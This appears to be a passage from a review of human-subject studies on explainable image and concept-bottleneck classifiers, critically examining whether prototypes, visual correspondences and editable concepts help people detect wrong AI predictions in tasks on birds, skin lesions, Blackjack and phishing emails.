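Kim and colleagues report that participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. This figure averages the four bird results and two for photographs of everyday objects (55.2% with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with BagNet), so most of the results behind it are for heatmaps. ProtoPNet had the lowest rate of the six, at 53.6%, and participants varied so much that this can't be distinguished from 50%, whereas ProtoTree's 62.8% is reliably higher than 50%.

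The difference between the first two columns shows how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. They accepted right predictions about 20 points more often than wrong ones with ProtoPNet, but only 3 points more often with ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues tried another version of the ProtoTree task, in which participants looked for the first step in the tree that they disagreed with, but accuracy was 52.8%, no better than guessing. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so the idea of a decision tree wasn't the obstacle.

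The reported accuracy of about 40% on the four-way task also averages very different results. It includes pictures that the model had misclassified, which the researchers used only with heatmaps. On misclassified birds, people with Grad-CAM chose the correct species 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked which species the model had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time, so they could often identify the model's prediction without recognizing that it was wrong. The researchers didn't test prototypes on misclassified pictures in this task, so it doesn't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the model is wrong.

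Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions, but they had no group without explanations. They argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, since the class names were hidden, and they compare their results with chance instead. But people without relevant information may still tend to believe an AI. If participants would have accepted 60% of predictions without explanations, the explanations did not increase their trust. The experiments show that people who see explanations accept most wrong predictions, but not that the explanations are the cause.

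Participants also overestimated how well they understood the method. They rated their understanding at 3.8 after the task, close to "good", and at 3.5 after learning their score. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. Even so, they were willing to give up some accuracy to have explanations.

### Matches that people don't see

A prototype explanation makes sense only if the pairs of patches that the model scores as similar also look similar to people. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of each pair and compared the ratings with the model's scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, practically zero.

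For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative in both tasks (−0.25 and −0.52), but neither was statistically significant. Judging from the published statistics, each was computed from only ten data points, which is too few to rule out a weak positive relationship, though a strong one is unlikely.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) later supported this finding with a simpler question. Participants saw two pairs of patches at a time and said which pairs showed the same thing. They accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's pairs and 35.0% of ProtoTree's. TesNet had the highest acceptance rate of the six prototype models, at 43.0%.

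One reason is that a model only has to separate the classes it has learned. If a bird's wing is slightly closer to one species' head prototype than to any other prototype, the match helps the model even though it looks absurd to a person. Davoodi and colleagues saw this in a version of TesNet with one prototype for each of seven kinds of cats, dogs and other animals. This version was about 88% accurate, but the matches looked very little alike.

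Good-looking prototypes can also tell the user little if the parts they show have no particular connection with the class. Participants in the same study found 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable on their own, compared with 65.5% of ProtoPNet's. But when Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people to guess one of ten everyday classes from its prototypes, the participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. The prototypes on ProtoTree's path to "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

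### The objections of Davoodi and colleagues

Davoodi and colleagues designed their experiments because they considered HIVE flawed. They object that it asked for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means. They also object that it scored participants' answers against the correct species, although nothing suggested that participants could tell 200 kinds of bird apart. They add that the rectangles around the prototypes could mislead, because a rectangle may include part of the bird when the model responded only to the background.

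Their most important objection is to how HIVE presented the decision process. ProtoPNet weighs all its prototypes together, but HIVE sorted them by class and hid the activation values, which measure how strongly each prototype matched. Participants therefore had to judge the calculation without seeing the values it used.

Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people can follow a model's decision process when they see more of it. They showed participants the ten strongest prototypes for a picture, in order, each with its strength relative to the top match and a number standing for its class. Participants then guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time with ProtoPNet and between 85% and 93% with three of its successors, but only 48.8% with ProtoPool, in which several classes share a prototype. The researchers left out ProtoTree because its structure didn't suit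 the task, and they considered HIVE's tests adequate for it.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because participants didn't need to compare any patches or even look at the bird. The instructions told them that the AI goes by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, so they could look for the class number that came up most often near the top of the list. The explanation revealed the output, much as the imaginary colouring for wolves and huskies did. Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the model gave the same label with the ten prototypes alone as with its full set. This was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

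Hiding the numbers makes the task much harder. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) showed people the prototypes for a model's two leading species, without scores, and asked which species the model had chosen. With PIP-Net, an established prototype model, 30 participants were right 60.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison in *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.5% for ProtoPNet on this kind of task, no better than chance. Missing numbers are not the only difference between the two tasks, because the model's two leading species are often hard to tell apart. Still, the gap between 51.5% and 96.0% suggests that the numbers provided most of the information.

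The objections therefore weaken some of HIVE's findings more than others. The complaint about ratings applies to the similarity scores, but Davoodi and colleagues found the same mismatch when they asked a simpler question. The complaint applies less to the acceptance rates, which depend only on whether a participant leaned towards "right" or "wrong", and it does not apply to the choice among four predictions. The hidden numbers are a better reason for doubt, since HIVE's participants might have followed ProtoPNet's reasoning more easily if they had seen them.

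These results do not overturn the finding on over-trust, because Davoodi and colleagues never asked whether a prediction was wrong. Activation values are also high when the model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, so showing them could make that prediction more convincing. Repeating the agreement task with and without the values would show whether this happens.

### Newer prototypes, the same question

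Designers of newer prototype models have tried to make the matches clearer. Pach and colleagues built LucidPPN because users couldn't tell whether two patches matched in colour or in shape. It processes a grey version of the picture separately from its colours and shows both comparisons, so a user might see that a head has the right shape but the wrong colour. On the two-species task, the 30 people who used LucidPPN were right 67.9% of the time, about eight points more than with PIP-Net. The difference was only just significant, and only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the new model can't be worse. Both models had classified all the pictures correctly, so the result doesn't show whether LucidPPN helps users catch mistakes.

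Borycki and colleagues again tested how people judge wrong predictions. Their method, EPIC, adds prototypes to an existing classifier without changing its outputs. For each of two image datasets, they asked 60 people to judge 20 predictions, as in HIVE's agreement task. On birds, participants accepted 61.1% of the right predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones, so random guessing would have been more accurate. On everyday objects, they accepted 63.7% of the right predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones.

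In Borycki and colleagues' comparison, people distinguished right from wrong predictions on birds best with the method from *InfoDisent* (2024). They accepted 80.7% of right predictions but still accepted 57.3% of wrong ones, a difference of 23 points, compared with 20 for ProtoPNet.

Other recent studies gave people different tasks. *ProDG* (2026) had participants choose which of two explanations better matched a picture, one built from the classes the model favoured and one from random classes. *DisParQ* (October 2026) asked 120 people to rate how consistently a prototype's example images showed the same feature, and to find the region where the model would locate that prototype in a new picture. They rated its prototypes as more consistent than those of two rival methods, but none of the 42 questions each person answered was about whether a prediction was right. Such tests can show that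 a prototype has a clear meaning, which it must have before people can use it to catch errors.

### Showing which parts match

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) included the group that HIVE lacked. The study tested classifiers that compare a picture directly with training photographs instead of learning prototypes. The more successful one on birds, CHM-Corr, first finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the picture as a whole. It then divides the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, matches the squares with parts of each photograph, and ranks the photographs by their five closest matches. The most common species among the top 20 becomes the label. The user sees up to five photographs of that species, with boxes around the matching parts.

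About 60 people used each kind of explanation to judge whether the labels were right, and half of the labels were wrong. Unlike HIVE's participants, they all saw the species' name, the model's confidence and some typical photographs of the species.

| Explanation, on birds | Overall accuracy | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| Similar whole photographs | 64.8% | 66.8% |
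| Similar photographs with matching parts (CHM-Corr) | 69.7% | 46.6% |

People without an explanation accepted 58.8% of the wrong predictions, close to HIVE's 60%. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result suggests that people readily believe wrong predictions even without an explanation. Showing whole photographs may have made this worse, because the classifier picks ones that resemble the picture, and they look convincing even when the species is wrong.

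Matching parts helped people reject more mistakes, but these people also accepted slightly fewer correct predictions (86.0%, compared with 89.9% for people without explanations). However, each row of the table comes from a different classifier, so the groups judged different pictures and different mistakes. A fairer comparison is with another group, who saw CHM-Corr's photographs without the boxes and were right 65.7% of the time. The boxes therefore seem to have added about four percentage points to accuracy.

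The benefit didn't extend to everyday objects. People without an explanation did best, with 81.6% accuracy, and the other groups scored between 75.8% and 78.9%. The boxes made no reliable difference. Most people can see that a photograph doesn't show a parachute, so they need a comparison less than when they judge an unfamiliar bird.

### Letting users choose the regions

If boxes help, people might learn more by moving them. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look …* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of CHM-Corr in which users choose the squares of the grid that the model compares, and the model then produces a new label and explanation. In the published example, CHM-Corr labels a cardinal as a summer tanager when it compares only the body, but labels it correctly when the user adds the beak.

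Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the original label was right. Those who could choose the regions were correct 73.57% of the time, compared with 72.68% for those who saw only the fixed explanation. Participants rejected 59.4% of the wrong labels when they could choose and 60.1% when they couldn't. With so few participants, the margin of error is at least five points, so a modest benefit from choosing is still possible.

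The average combines cases with different results. When the original label was wrong and the participant's choice of regions led the model to the right species, participants rejected the original label 65.4% of the time. When the model repeated its wrong label, they rejected it only 52.6% of the time. They seem to have taken the repetition as confirmation, although a model can make the same mistake whichever regions it uses. Participants tried about two selections per picture. The birds were mostly large and well centred, so the model was often already using sensible regions. Choosing the regions might help more in cluttered scenes, where a model is more likely to use the wrong ones.

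## Correcting a model's concepts: dermatologists and Blackjack players

Users of a concept bottleneck model can correct the concepts it has detected, instead of choosing where it looks. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections make a model more accurate, but in their test a program made them, replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people make the corrections.

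### Corrections by a program

One of Koh and colleagues' models graded knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Correcting two concepts on every X-ray reduced its typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of concepts before its accuracy rose much, probably because the program chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

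The program had advantages that a person lacks. It knew the true value of every concept it changed, and for the X-rays it changed them in an order worked out beforehand on other X-rays. It also replaced related bird attributes together, so a single step could switch "red wing" off and "black wing" on. The bird results assume that experts never misidentify a concept, so Koh and colleagues call them optimistic. They thought a radiologist working with the model might outperform either one alone, but said only human studies could show this.

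Correcting a model's concept values can even make its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one version of the arthritis model mainly to predict the grade, with little emphasis on the concepts. Its concept values matched the named concepts less closely, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased its error.

### Sliders for skin images and playing cards

Furby and colleagues ran two experiments, which they describe as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in a joint task. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten photographs showed a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then whether the growth was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only seven of the ten in the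 study. All the experts saw the model's label and concepts, and could change any concept with a slider. Half also saw attribution maps.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. They played the first game unaided. In the other 14, a model used the cards to suggest whether to take another card, stop, or give up the hand for a smaller loss. Its concepts included the value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won.

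The players were in eight groups of 13. Half of the groups used a model that chose the best move for 98.9% of its test images, and the other half used one that did so for 81.3%. (The higher figures in the paper's results section are the models' accuracies on concepts.) The researchers made the second model weaker by training it on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens. With each model, one group saw only the label, a second also saw the concepts, a third could also change the concepts, and a fourth had attribution maps as well.

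### Correcting errors and exploring the model

Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders. They made 93 changes across 32 of the experiment's 120 judgements, and two people together made almost 60 of the changes. Of the 52 Blackjack players who had sliders, 23 used them. They made 243 changes on just 60 moves, although the 52 players completed 728 games with the model.

Furby and colleagues divided the changes into error corrections and "feature adjustments", which they interpret as participants exploring how the model responds or being unsure about a concept. A change counted as a correction if the participant changed that concept only once for the image and left the slider within 0.1 of either end of its 0-to-1 scale.

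| | Changes | Corrections | Exploration | Changed the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | 93 | 48 | 45 | 14 |
| Blackjack, more accurate model | 84 | 11 | 73 | 13 |
| Blackjack, less accurate model | 159 | 72 | 87 | 16 |

This division depends only on how the slider moved, not on whether the concept was wrong. Switching a concept off to see what happens counts as correcting an error, while dragging a missed concept up to 0.85 counts as exploring. Bogani and colleagues also criticise using sliders for yes-or-no concepts, because middle values are hard to interpret. The dealer's card is either a ten or it isn't, so 0.5 has no obvious meaning. Some of the "exploration" may therefore have come from people who weren't sure where to leave the slider.

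The pattern is still plausible. Players with the more accurate model had few errors to correct, and most of their changes counted as exploration. Participants also made fewer changes as both experiments went on, except when the Blackjack models had misread the cards. In those cases, players kept making about two changes per move, which suggests they noticed the mistakes. Furby and colleagues think the general decline shows that people had learned how the model responds, though they accept that the novelty may also have worn off.

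### Why better concepts rarely gave better labels

People's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, or left their accuracy about the same, in the skin experiment and with the less accurate Blackjack model. But the model's labels improved only with the less accurate Blackjack model. On the skin images, one to three changes left the labels about as accurate as before, and with the more accurate Blackjack model, the labels got worse.

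Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the models rely on different concepts. They point out that few changes altered the label, which suggests that participants were adjusting concepts the model gives little weight. This would fit Barker and colleagues' finding that the bird attributes people considered relevant were poor ones for the model.

But a good correction might leave the label unchanged for other reasons. Suppose a simple model answers "malignant" when a growth's points add up to more than zero, and it gives one growth 1.5 points. A dermatologist sees that the model has wrongly detected a plaque, which is worth 0.6 points, and switches that concept off. The total falls to 0.9, so the answer is still "malignant". The correction was right and the concept mattered, but the label would change only after further corrections. When the experts intervened on an image, they changed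 an average of 2.5 of the 22 concepts.

Most of the labels were also right to begin with. When a model is right about 99% of the time, interventions can fix very few labels, while users who explore can easily turn a right label into a wrong one. This alone could explain why only the less accurate Blackjack model improved.

The Blackjack concepts probably caused another difficulty. Bogani and colleagues give the example of a concept for whether the dealer's cards are worth 10. If each card value had its own concept, correcting a misread card would take two changes: switching off the wrong value and switching on the right one. After the first change, the model would suggest a move for an impossible hand. Koh and colleagues' program avoided this problem with the birds by replacing related attributes together.

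Training can also affect how a model responds to corrections. The part that computes the label may have learned from predicted concept values, such as 0.7 for a plaque that is present, so a corrected value of 1 differs from most of its training inputs. Koh and colleagues found that when the program replaced every concept, the arthritis models whose final part had learned from true values did better than those whose final part had learned from predictions. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) also recommends training on true values, because they show more clearly which concepts belong to which label. However, a model trained only on zeros and ones may respond unpredictably to a slider left at 0.5.

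### Did the dermatologists decide better?

The experts didn't have to follow the revised label, so intervening could have helped them even when the label stayed wrong. For example, a dermatologist who sees that the model relied on a plaque that isn't there has a reason to discount its advice. The seven experts who intervened were right on 78.6% of their images, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. With so few people, the margin of error on this difference is about 11 points, so a substantial benefit or harm is possible.

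Together, the 12 experts were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. The experiment had no unaided group, so they might have scored the same without the model. It also had no group that saw only the label, or only the label and the concepts, so it can't separate the effects of the advice, the explanation and the interventions. The experts' overall accuracy and agreement with the model imply that they followed roughly nine in ten of its right labels and half of its wrong ones.

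Experts agreed with the model's label on 81.8% of the 88 images where they left the sliders alone, and with its original label on 65.6% of the 32 where they intervened. Because 65.6% is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, Furby and colleagues argue that interventions help people calibrate their trust, and that people who don't intervene trust the model too much.

An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is weak evidence that people trust the model when they should, because they may be agreeing with it on images it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 images, and a person agrees with it on 49 of those and on 21 of the other 30. The agreement rate is 70%, but the person is right on only 49 + 9 = 58 images.

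The disagreement may also have led to the interventions, since an expert who thought a label was wrong had more reason to open the concepts and change them. The difference in agreement is also uncertain. Furby and colleagues report it as significant (p = 0.03), but they used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, and even that test would assume that several judgements by the same person are independent.

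The accuracy figures compare experts, while the agreement figures compare images, so the two results together don't show that experts who intervened followed the model less and were just as accurate. Of the 88 images without interventions, 38 came from experts who had intervened on other images.

### Did the Blackjack players decide better?

The lay experiment had more comparison groups. The table shows the share of correct moves, averaged over players, and splits the players who had sliders by whether they used them.

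| What players saw | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders and maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Sliders and maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |

Players who saw the concepts without sliders were about five points more accurate than those who saw only the label. Furby and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.042), again using a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

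The 23 people who intervened averaged 84.7% and the other players 83.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The published table has these two figures the other way round, but that would contradict both the subgroups and the overall average of 83.6%.)

The largest gap was between players with the less accurate model who used their sliders and those who didn't (84.3% against 75.7%). Koh and colleagues had expected interventions to be particularly useful where people can identify the concepts more easily than the label. Blackjack fits this, because anyone can read the cards but few people know the best move for every hand. But the players chose whether to intervene, and those careful enough to check the model's reading of the cards may also play more carefully. Each subgroup that intervened also had only about six people, so this gap too could be due to chance.

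Comparing everyone who had sliders with everyone who saw only the label and concepts avoids the problem of self-selection, and it shows no consistent benefit from the option to intervene. The paper doesn't give a combined average for each slider group, but it must lie between the averages for those who used the sliders and those who didn't. With the more accurate model, both slider groups therefore did worse than the players who could only read the concepts, who averaged 91.0%. With the less accurate model, the group with sliders and maps did better than the players who could only read the concepts, while the group with sliders alone could have done better or worse.

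Players agreed with the model's original label almost as often on moves where they intervened (76.7%) as on moves where they didn't (77.1%). Agreement on moves with interventions rises to 86.7% if it includes a match with any label the model showed, before or after a change. By that measure, a player who moves the sliders until the model suggests the move they already had in mind counts as agreeing with it.

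Furby and colleagues suggest that interventions can lead to over-trust, because agreement rose without a matching gain in accuracy. With the more accurate model, though, players would probably have done better to follow the original suggestions more often. They did so on only 80% of moves, and no group came close to the 98.9% that the model scored in testing. (It may have been less accurate on the hands people actually played, since players were right more often than they agreed with it.)

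In the unaided first game, players made the correct move 74.4% of the time. They did better in the later games with the model, but by then they had also practiced more, and no group played all 15 games without help. Bogani and colleagues later ran a larger experiment that included an unaided group.

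## Concept bottlenecks as decision support: phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models in two studies, one on emails (363 people) and one on sparrows (342 people). Each study had four groups of 85 to 95 people. One group worked unaided, one saw only the model's label, one saw the label and the concepts, and one saw both and could edit the concepts.

Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight, so anyone who always followed it would score 80%. The instructions warned against trusting it blindly, and the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus. The model used only six concepts, to limit how much people had to take in.

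The two tasks were meant to be opposites in how familiar the decision was and how easy the concepts were to judge. Most people have had to decide whether an email is a scam, but they may disagree about whether it has an "operational tone". Few people can tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow, but almost anyone can check a clear photograph for a striped chest. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts, they agreed on 74% of the labels for the emails and 90% for the sparrows. Participants felt less sure about the sparrows, giving the highest confidence rating to 12% of their answers, compared with 25% for emails, but their unaided accuracy was similar (73% for sparrows and 76% for emails).

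The emails came from PhishFuzzer, which *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) describes as a set of real emails and machine-written variants, with details of senders, links and attachments. Bogani and colleagues used only emails written by people. They removed the senders' addresses and replaced names with placeholders, because a suspicious address could have revealed a scam without the concepts.

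### What the boxes leave out

Participants saw each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. Clicking the box switched the concept on or off, so participants couldn't set it partway, as they could with the sliders in the Blackjack experiment.

The model gives each concept a strength between −1 and +1, rather than marking it as present or absent, then multiplies each strength by a weight and adds up the results. The invented weights in the earlier sparrow example were +2 for a striped chest and −1 for a warm-coloured eyebrow. With these weights, a bird with strengths of 0.9 for the stripes and 0.2 for the eyebrow gets 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 points, and the model predicts "Savannah sparrow". If the strengths are the other way round, the total is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and the prediction is "Le Conte's sparrow". Both birds have the same two blue boxes. Participants were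 told in the instructions that this could happen, but they never saw the strengths and couldn't retrace the calculation.

The sparrow model was also poor at detecting its concepts. The published precision and recall figures imply that it got about 38% of them wrong on the 59 test photographs of the two species, or an average of more than two of the six per photograph. It detected a striped chest in about 54 photographs, but only 30 were labelled as having one. One likely reason is that the detectors were trained only on 198 other species. The study used easier images, in which the model had at most two concepts wrong whenever it identified the species correctly.

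Some boxes also had names that didn't match what their detectors had learned. The "crested head" detector was trained on brown crowns, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector was trained on buff napes (the nape is the back of the neck). A participant who switched off "crested head" because the bird had no crest may have overruled a correct detection of a brown crown.

### Emails: help with the model's mistakes

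| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Visible concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone, by design | 80% | 80% |

On emails, all three groups with the model did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. The label alone accounted for five of the seven points gained.

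The concepts made more difference on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = .047). Unaided people did about as well as those who saw the concepts. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them better at recognising scams.

This result is fragile because the group with editable concepts saw the same boxes, yet its advantage over the label-only group on these emails was smaller and not significant.

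Visible concepts didn't seem to help when the model was right. The published averages imply that people judged about 87% of those emails correctly when they saw the concepts and about 88% when they saw only the label. The overall gain therefore depends on how often the model errs. In the study, the model was wrong on a fifth of the emails, and a 13-point gain on those added 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 points. In testing, the model was right on 92.3% of emails, and at that rate the same gain would add only one point.

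If participants behaved the same way with the model at its usual accuracy, both groups would be right about 85% of the time, which is less often than if they always followed the model. The 85% estimate may be too low, because the researchers deliberately made about half the emails challenging.

### Sparrows: help with the model's correct answers

On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group (p = .016 for visible and p = .005 for editable concepts), while the label-only group did not (p = .512). But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group when compared directly, so these results don't establish that concepts are better than a label.

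Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the concept groups also read a list of the six features, with pictures of where to look and the species that each feature suggests. This list might help beginners even without the model. A group given the list but no model would have shown how much of the nine- or ten-point gain over unaided people came from the list.

The researchers also excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow study, compared with 9% from the email study. Most of those excluded from the sparrow study had failed an attention check, including 130 in the unaided group but only 9 in the group with editable concepts. If the checks removed careless people, they removed more from the unaided group, which would make the benefit of the concepts look smaller. The researchers first assigned 400 people at random, then placed another 151 in the groups that were short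 of participants. The results were the same when they used only the first 400.

Splitting the results by whether the model was right shows where the gains came from. People with editable concepts were correct on 89% of the birds that the model got right and 60% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 80% of the birds, so this group's overall accuracy was 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 60% = 83%, which matches the published average. We can calculate the other three groups' accuracy on the model's errors from their averages. The label-only group, for example, scored 79% overall and 85% when the model was right, so it scored (79% − 0.8 × 85%) / 0.2 = 55% when the model was wrong.

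| Support, on sparrows | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Visible concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" were calculated from rounded percentages and could be off by four or five points. The five-point gap between the label-only and visible-concepts groups may be mostly due to rounding, since the published statistical model estimates nearly the same result for both groups on cases the AI model got wrong.

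Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups when the model was wrong, but they used a strict correction for twelve comparisons. Without the correction, the p-values would be about .008 for the unaided group against the label-only group and .005 against the visible-concepts group. Wrong labels probably did mislead people, and there is no sign that seeing the concepts protected them.

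The gains came from the birds that the model named correctly. On these, all three groups that had the model's help did significantly better than the unaided group. The concept groups were four or five points ahead of the label-only group, but this difference was not significant. This is the reverse of the email study, where the concepts helped with the model's mistakes and made no visible difference to its correct answers.

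### The third who never edited

In both studies, about a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). The groups averaged 6.9 edits on emails and 9.6 on sparrows over the ten items.

People mostly edited concepts that the model had got wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, where it is harder to say which detections are wrong, they changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the correct ones. If the people who never edited saw a typical share of the errors, those who did edit corrected about half of the wrong concepts on sparrows and a third on emails.

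When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 people who never edited a sparrow's concepts, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The group's advantage over the label-only group, which scored 79%, was statistically significant only after this exclusion, and the result was borderline (p = .049).

As with the Blackjack players who used their sliders, the people who edited may have been more careful. Judging from the averages, the 30 excluded people were right about 77% of the time, close to the label-only group's rate. The label-only group presumably also contained careless people, but there was no similar way to identify and exclude them.

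Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. However, the exclusion did raise the editable-concepts group's odds of a correct answer on emails, from 1.15 to 1.41 times those of the label-only group. On sparrows, it raised them from 1.39 to 1.89 times. The increase on emails was smaller, and the resulting lead was not significant, but it is what one would expect if editors were simply more careful.

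Most of the improvement from 83% to 86% came from cases where the model was right, although the researchers attribute it mainly to resisting the model's errors. Accuracy rose more on the errors (from 60% to 65%) than on the model's correct answers (from 89% to 91%). But there were four times as many correct answers, so they contributed 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points to the average, while the errors contributed 0.2 × 5 = 1. The editors' lead over the label-only group was significant only when the model was right (p = .031).

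Comparing images gives better evidence that editing helps. Participants correctly identified 88% of the sparrows whose concepts they edited and 79% of the others. The difference remained when the researchers excluded people who never edited, so it doesn't come only from comparing careful people with careless ones. However, the instructions asked people to correct the concepts even if they agreed with the label. Some may have recognised the bird first and then corrected the concepts, in which case the edits would be a result of knowing the answer. On emails, accuracy was almost the same with edits (82%) and without them (83%).

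Corrections could also improve the email model much less than the sparrow model. When the researchers gave each model the annotated concepts for its test items, the sparrow model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%, but the email model's rose only from 92.3% to about 93%. Someone who corrected every concept in an email would rarely get a better label. This could explain why editing seemed to help only on sparrows, even if people had found the email concepts clear.

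Editing can also do harm by turning a correct label into a wrong one. In the bird task of Nguyen and colleagues, where users chose the image regions that the model compared, participants accepted 90.8% of correct labels when the model repeated them after a change, but only 75.2% when the change made it switch to a wrong label. The sparrow results show no sign of such harm overall, since people with editable concepts did about as well as people with visible ones when the model was right.

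### More confidence, slightly lower ratings

Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups on emails. On sparrows, median confidence on a 0-to-6 scale was 4 for people with editable concepts and 3 for unaided people (p = .025). No other pair of groups differed significantly, so it isn't clear that the concepts raised confidence more than a label would.

Overall trust in the model, averaged over eight questions, didn't differ significantly between the three supported groups in either study. After the researchers excluded people who never edited, editors agreed less than the label-only group with one statement, that the system could do the task better than a novice. The medians on the seven-point scale were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. A difference on one of eight questions could easily be due to chance, but the same question showed a difference in both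 studies.

The lower ratings weren't more accurate, because the model's 80% was better than unaided people achieved on either task. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing may have undermined trust, but as with the dermatologists, doubts about the model may instead have led people to edit.

Experiments on correcting other systems offer some support for the first explanation. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had some participants correct the boxes that a simulated system drew around objects in pictures. These participants trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Whether they believed that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. Honeycutt and colleagues found no such effect in a more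 subjective task, where participants corrected the words that a system used to identify a text's topic. The sparrow ratings fit this pattern, but the email ratings don't, because editors rated the system lower even though the email concepts were subjective.

### When a concept is wrong and the label is right

A model can label a bird correctly and still get a concept wrong. Bogani and colleagues explored whether such errors led people to reject the correct label. They used only the sparrow study because they couldn't agree well enough on which email concepts were wrong.

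Among people who could see the concepts but not edit them, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time when every concept is correct has odds of 9 to 1. One wrong concept would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1 (87%), and two to about 4.7 to 1 (82%). Among people who could edit the concepts, the multiplier was slightly above 1 (1.12 in the paper's text, 1.21 in its table).

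The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = .042), and the researchers could not rule out in either group that wrong concepts had no effect. They describe the analysis as exploratory and probably too small. Each bird had at most two wrong concepts, so the analysis also provides little evidence about a model that gets half of its concepts wrong.

They interpret the result as a loss of trust in the model, which the ability to edit may prevent. But people might also have answered wrongly because they believed the boxes. If the box for "striped chest" is grey on a Savannah sparrow, a participant who doesn't look closely may conclude it is a Le Conte's sparrow. Being able to click on a box may encourage people to check it against the picture. If the problem is lost trust, the designer would have to restore it after a visible mistake, but if people believe the boxes too readily,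 the designer would have to make them more sceptical.

Other experiments have found that wrong explanations can make decisions worse. Baer and colleagues describe one in which deliberately incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy at classifying birds, especially among non-experts. They also note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether such explanations reduce trust. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025), 489 people judged emails with either generic advice or advice based on features of the email. The specific advice worked better, but mistakes in it could reduce accuracy.

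### Three proposed conditions

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models can improve decisions, and are more likely to do so when users are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and users edit the concepts.

The first two conditions come from comparing the studies, which differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. One used text and the other used photographs. The sparrow task was also less familiar and had clearer concepts, and corrections could improve its model much more. Separating the two conditions would require testing at least two more combinations, such as an unfamiliar task with subjective concepts and a familiar one with objective concepts.

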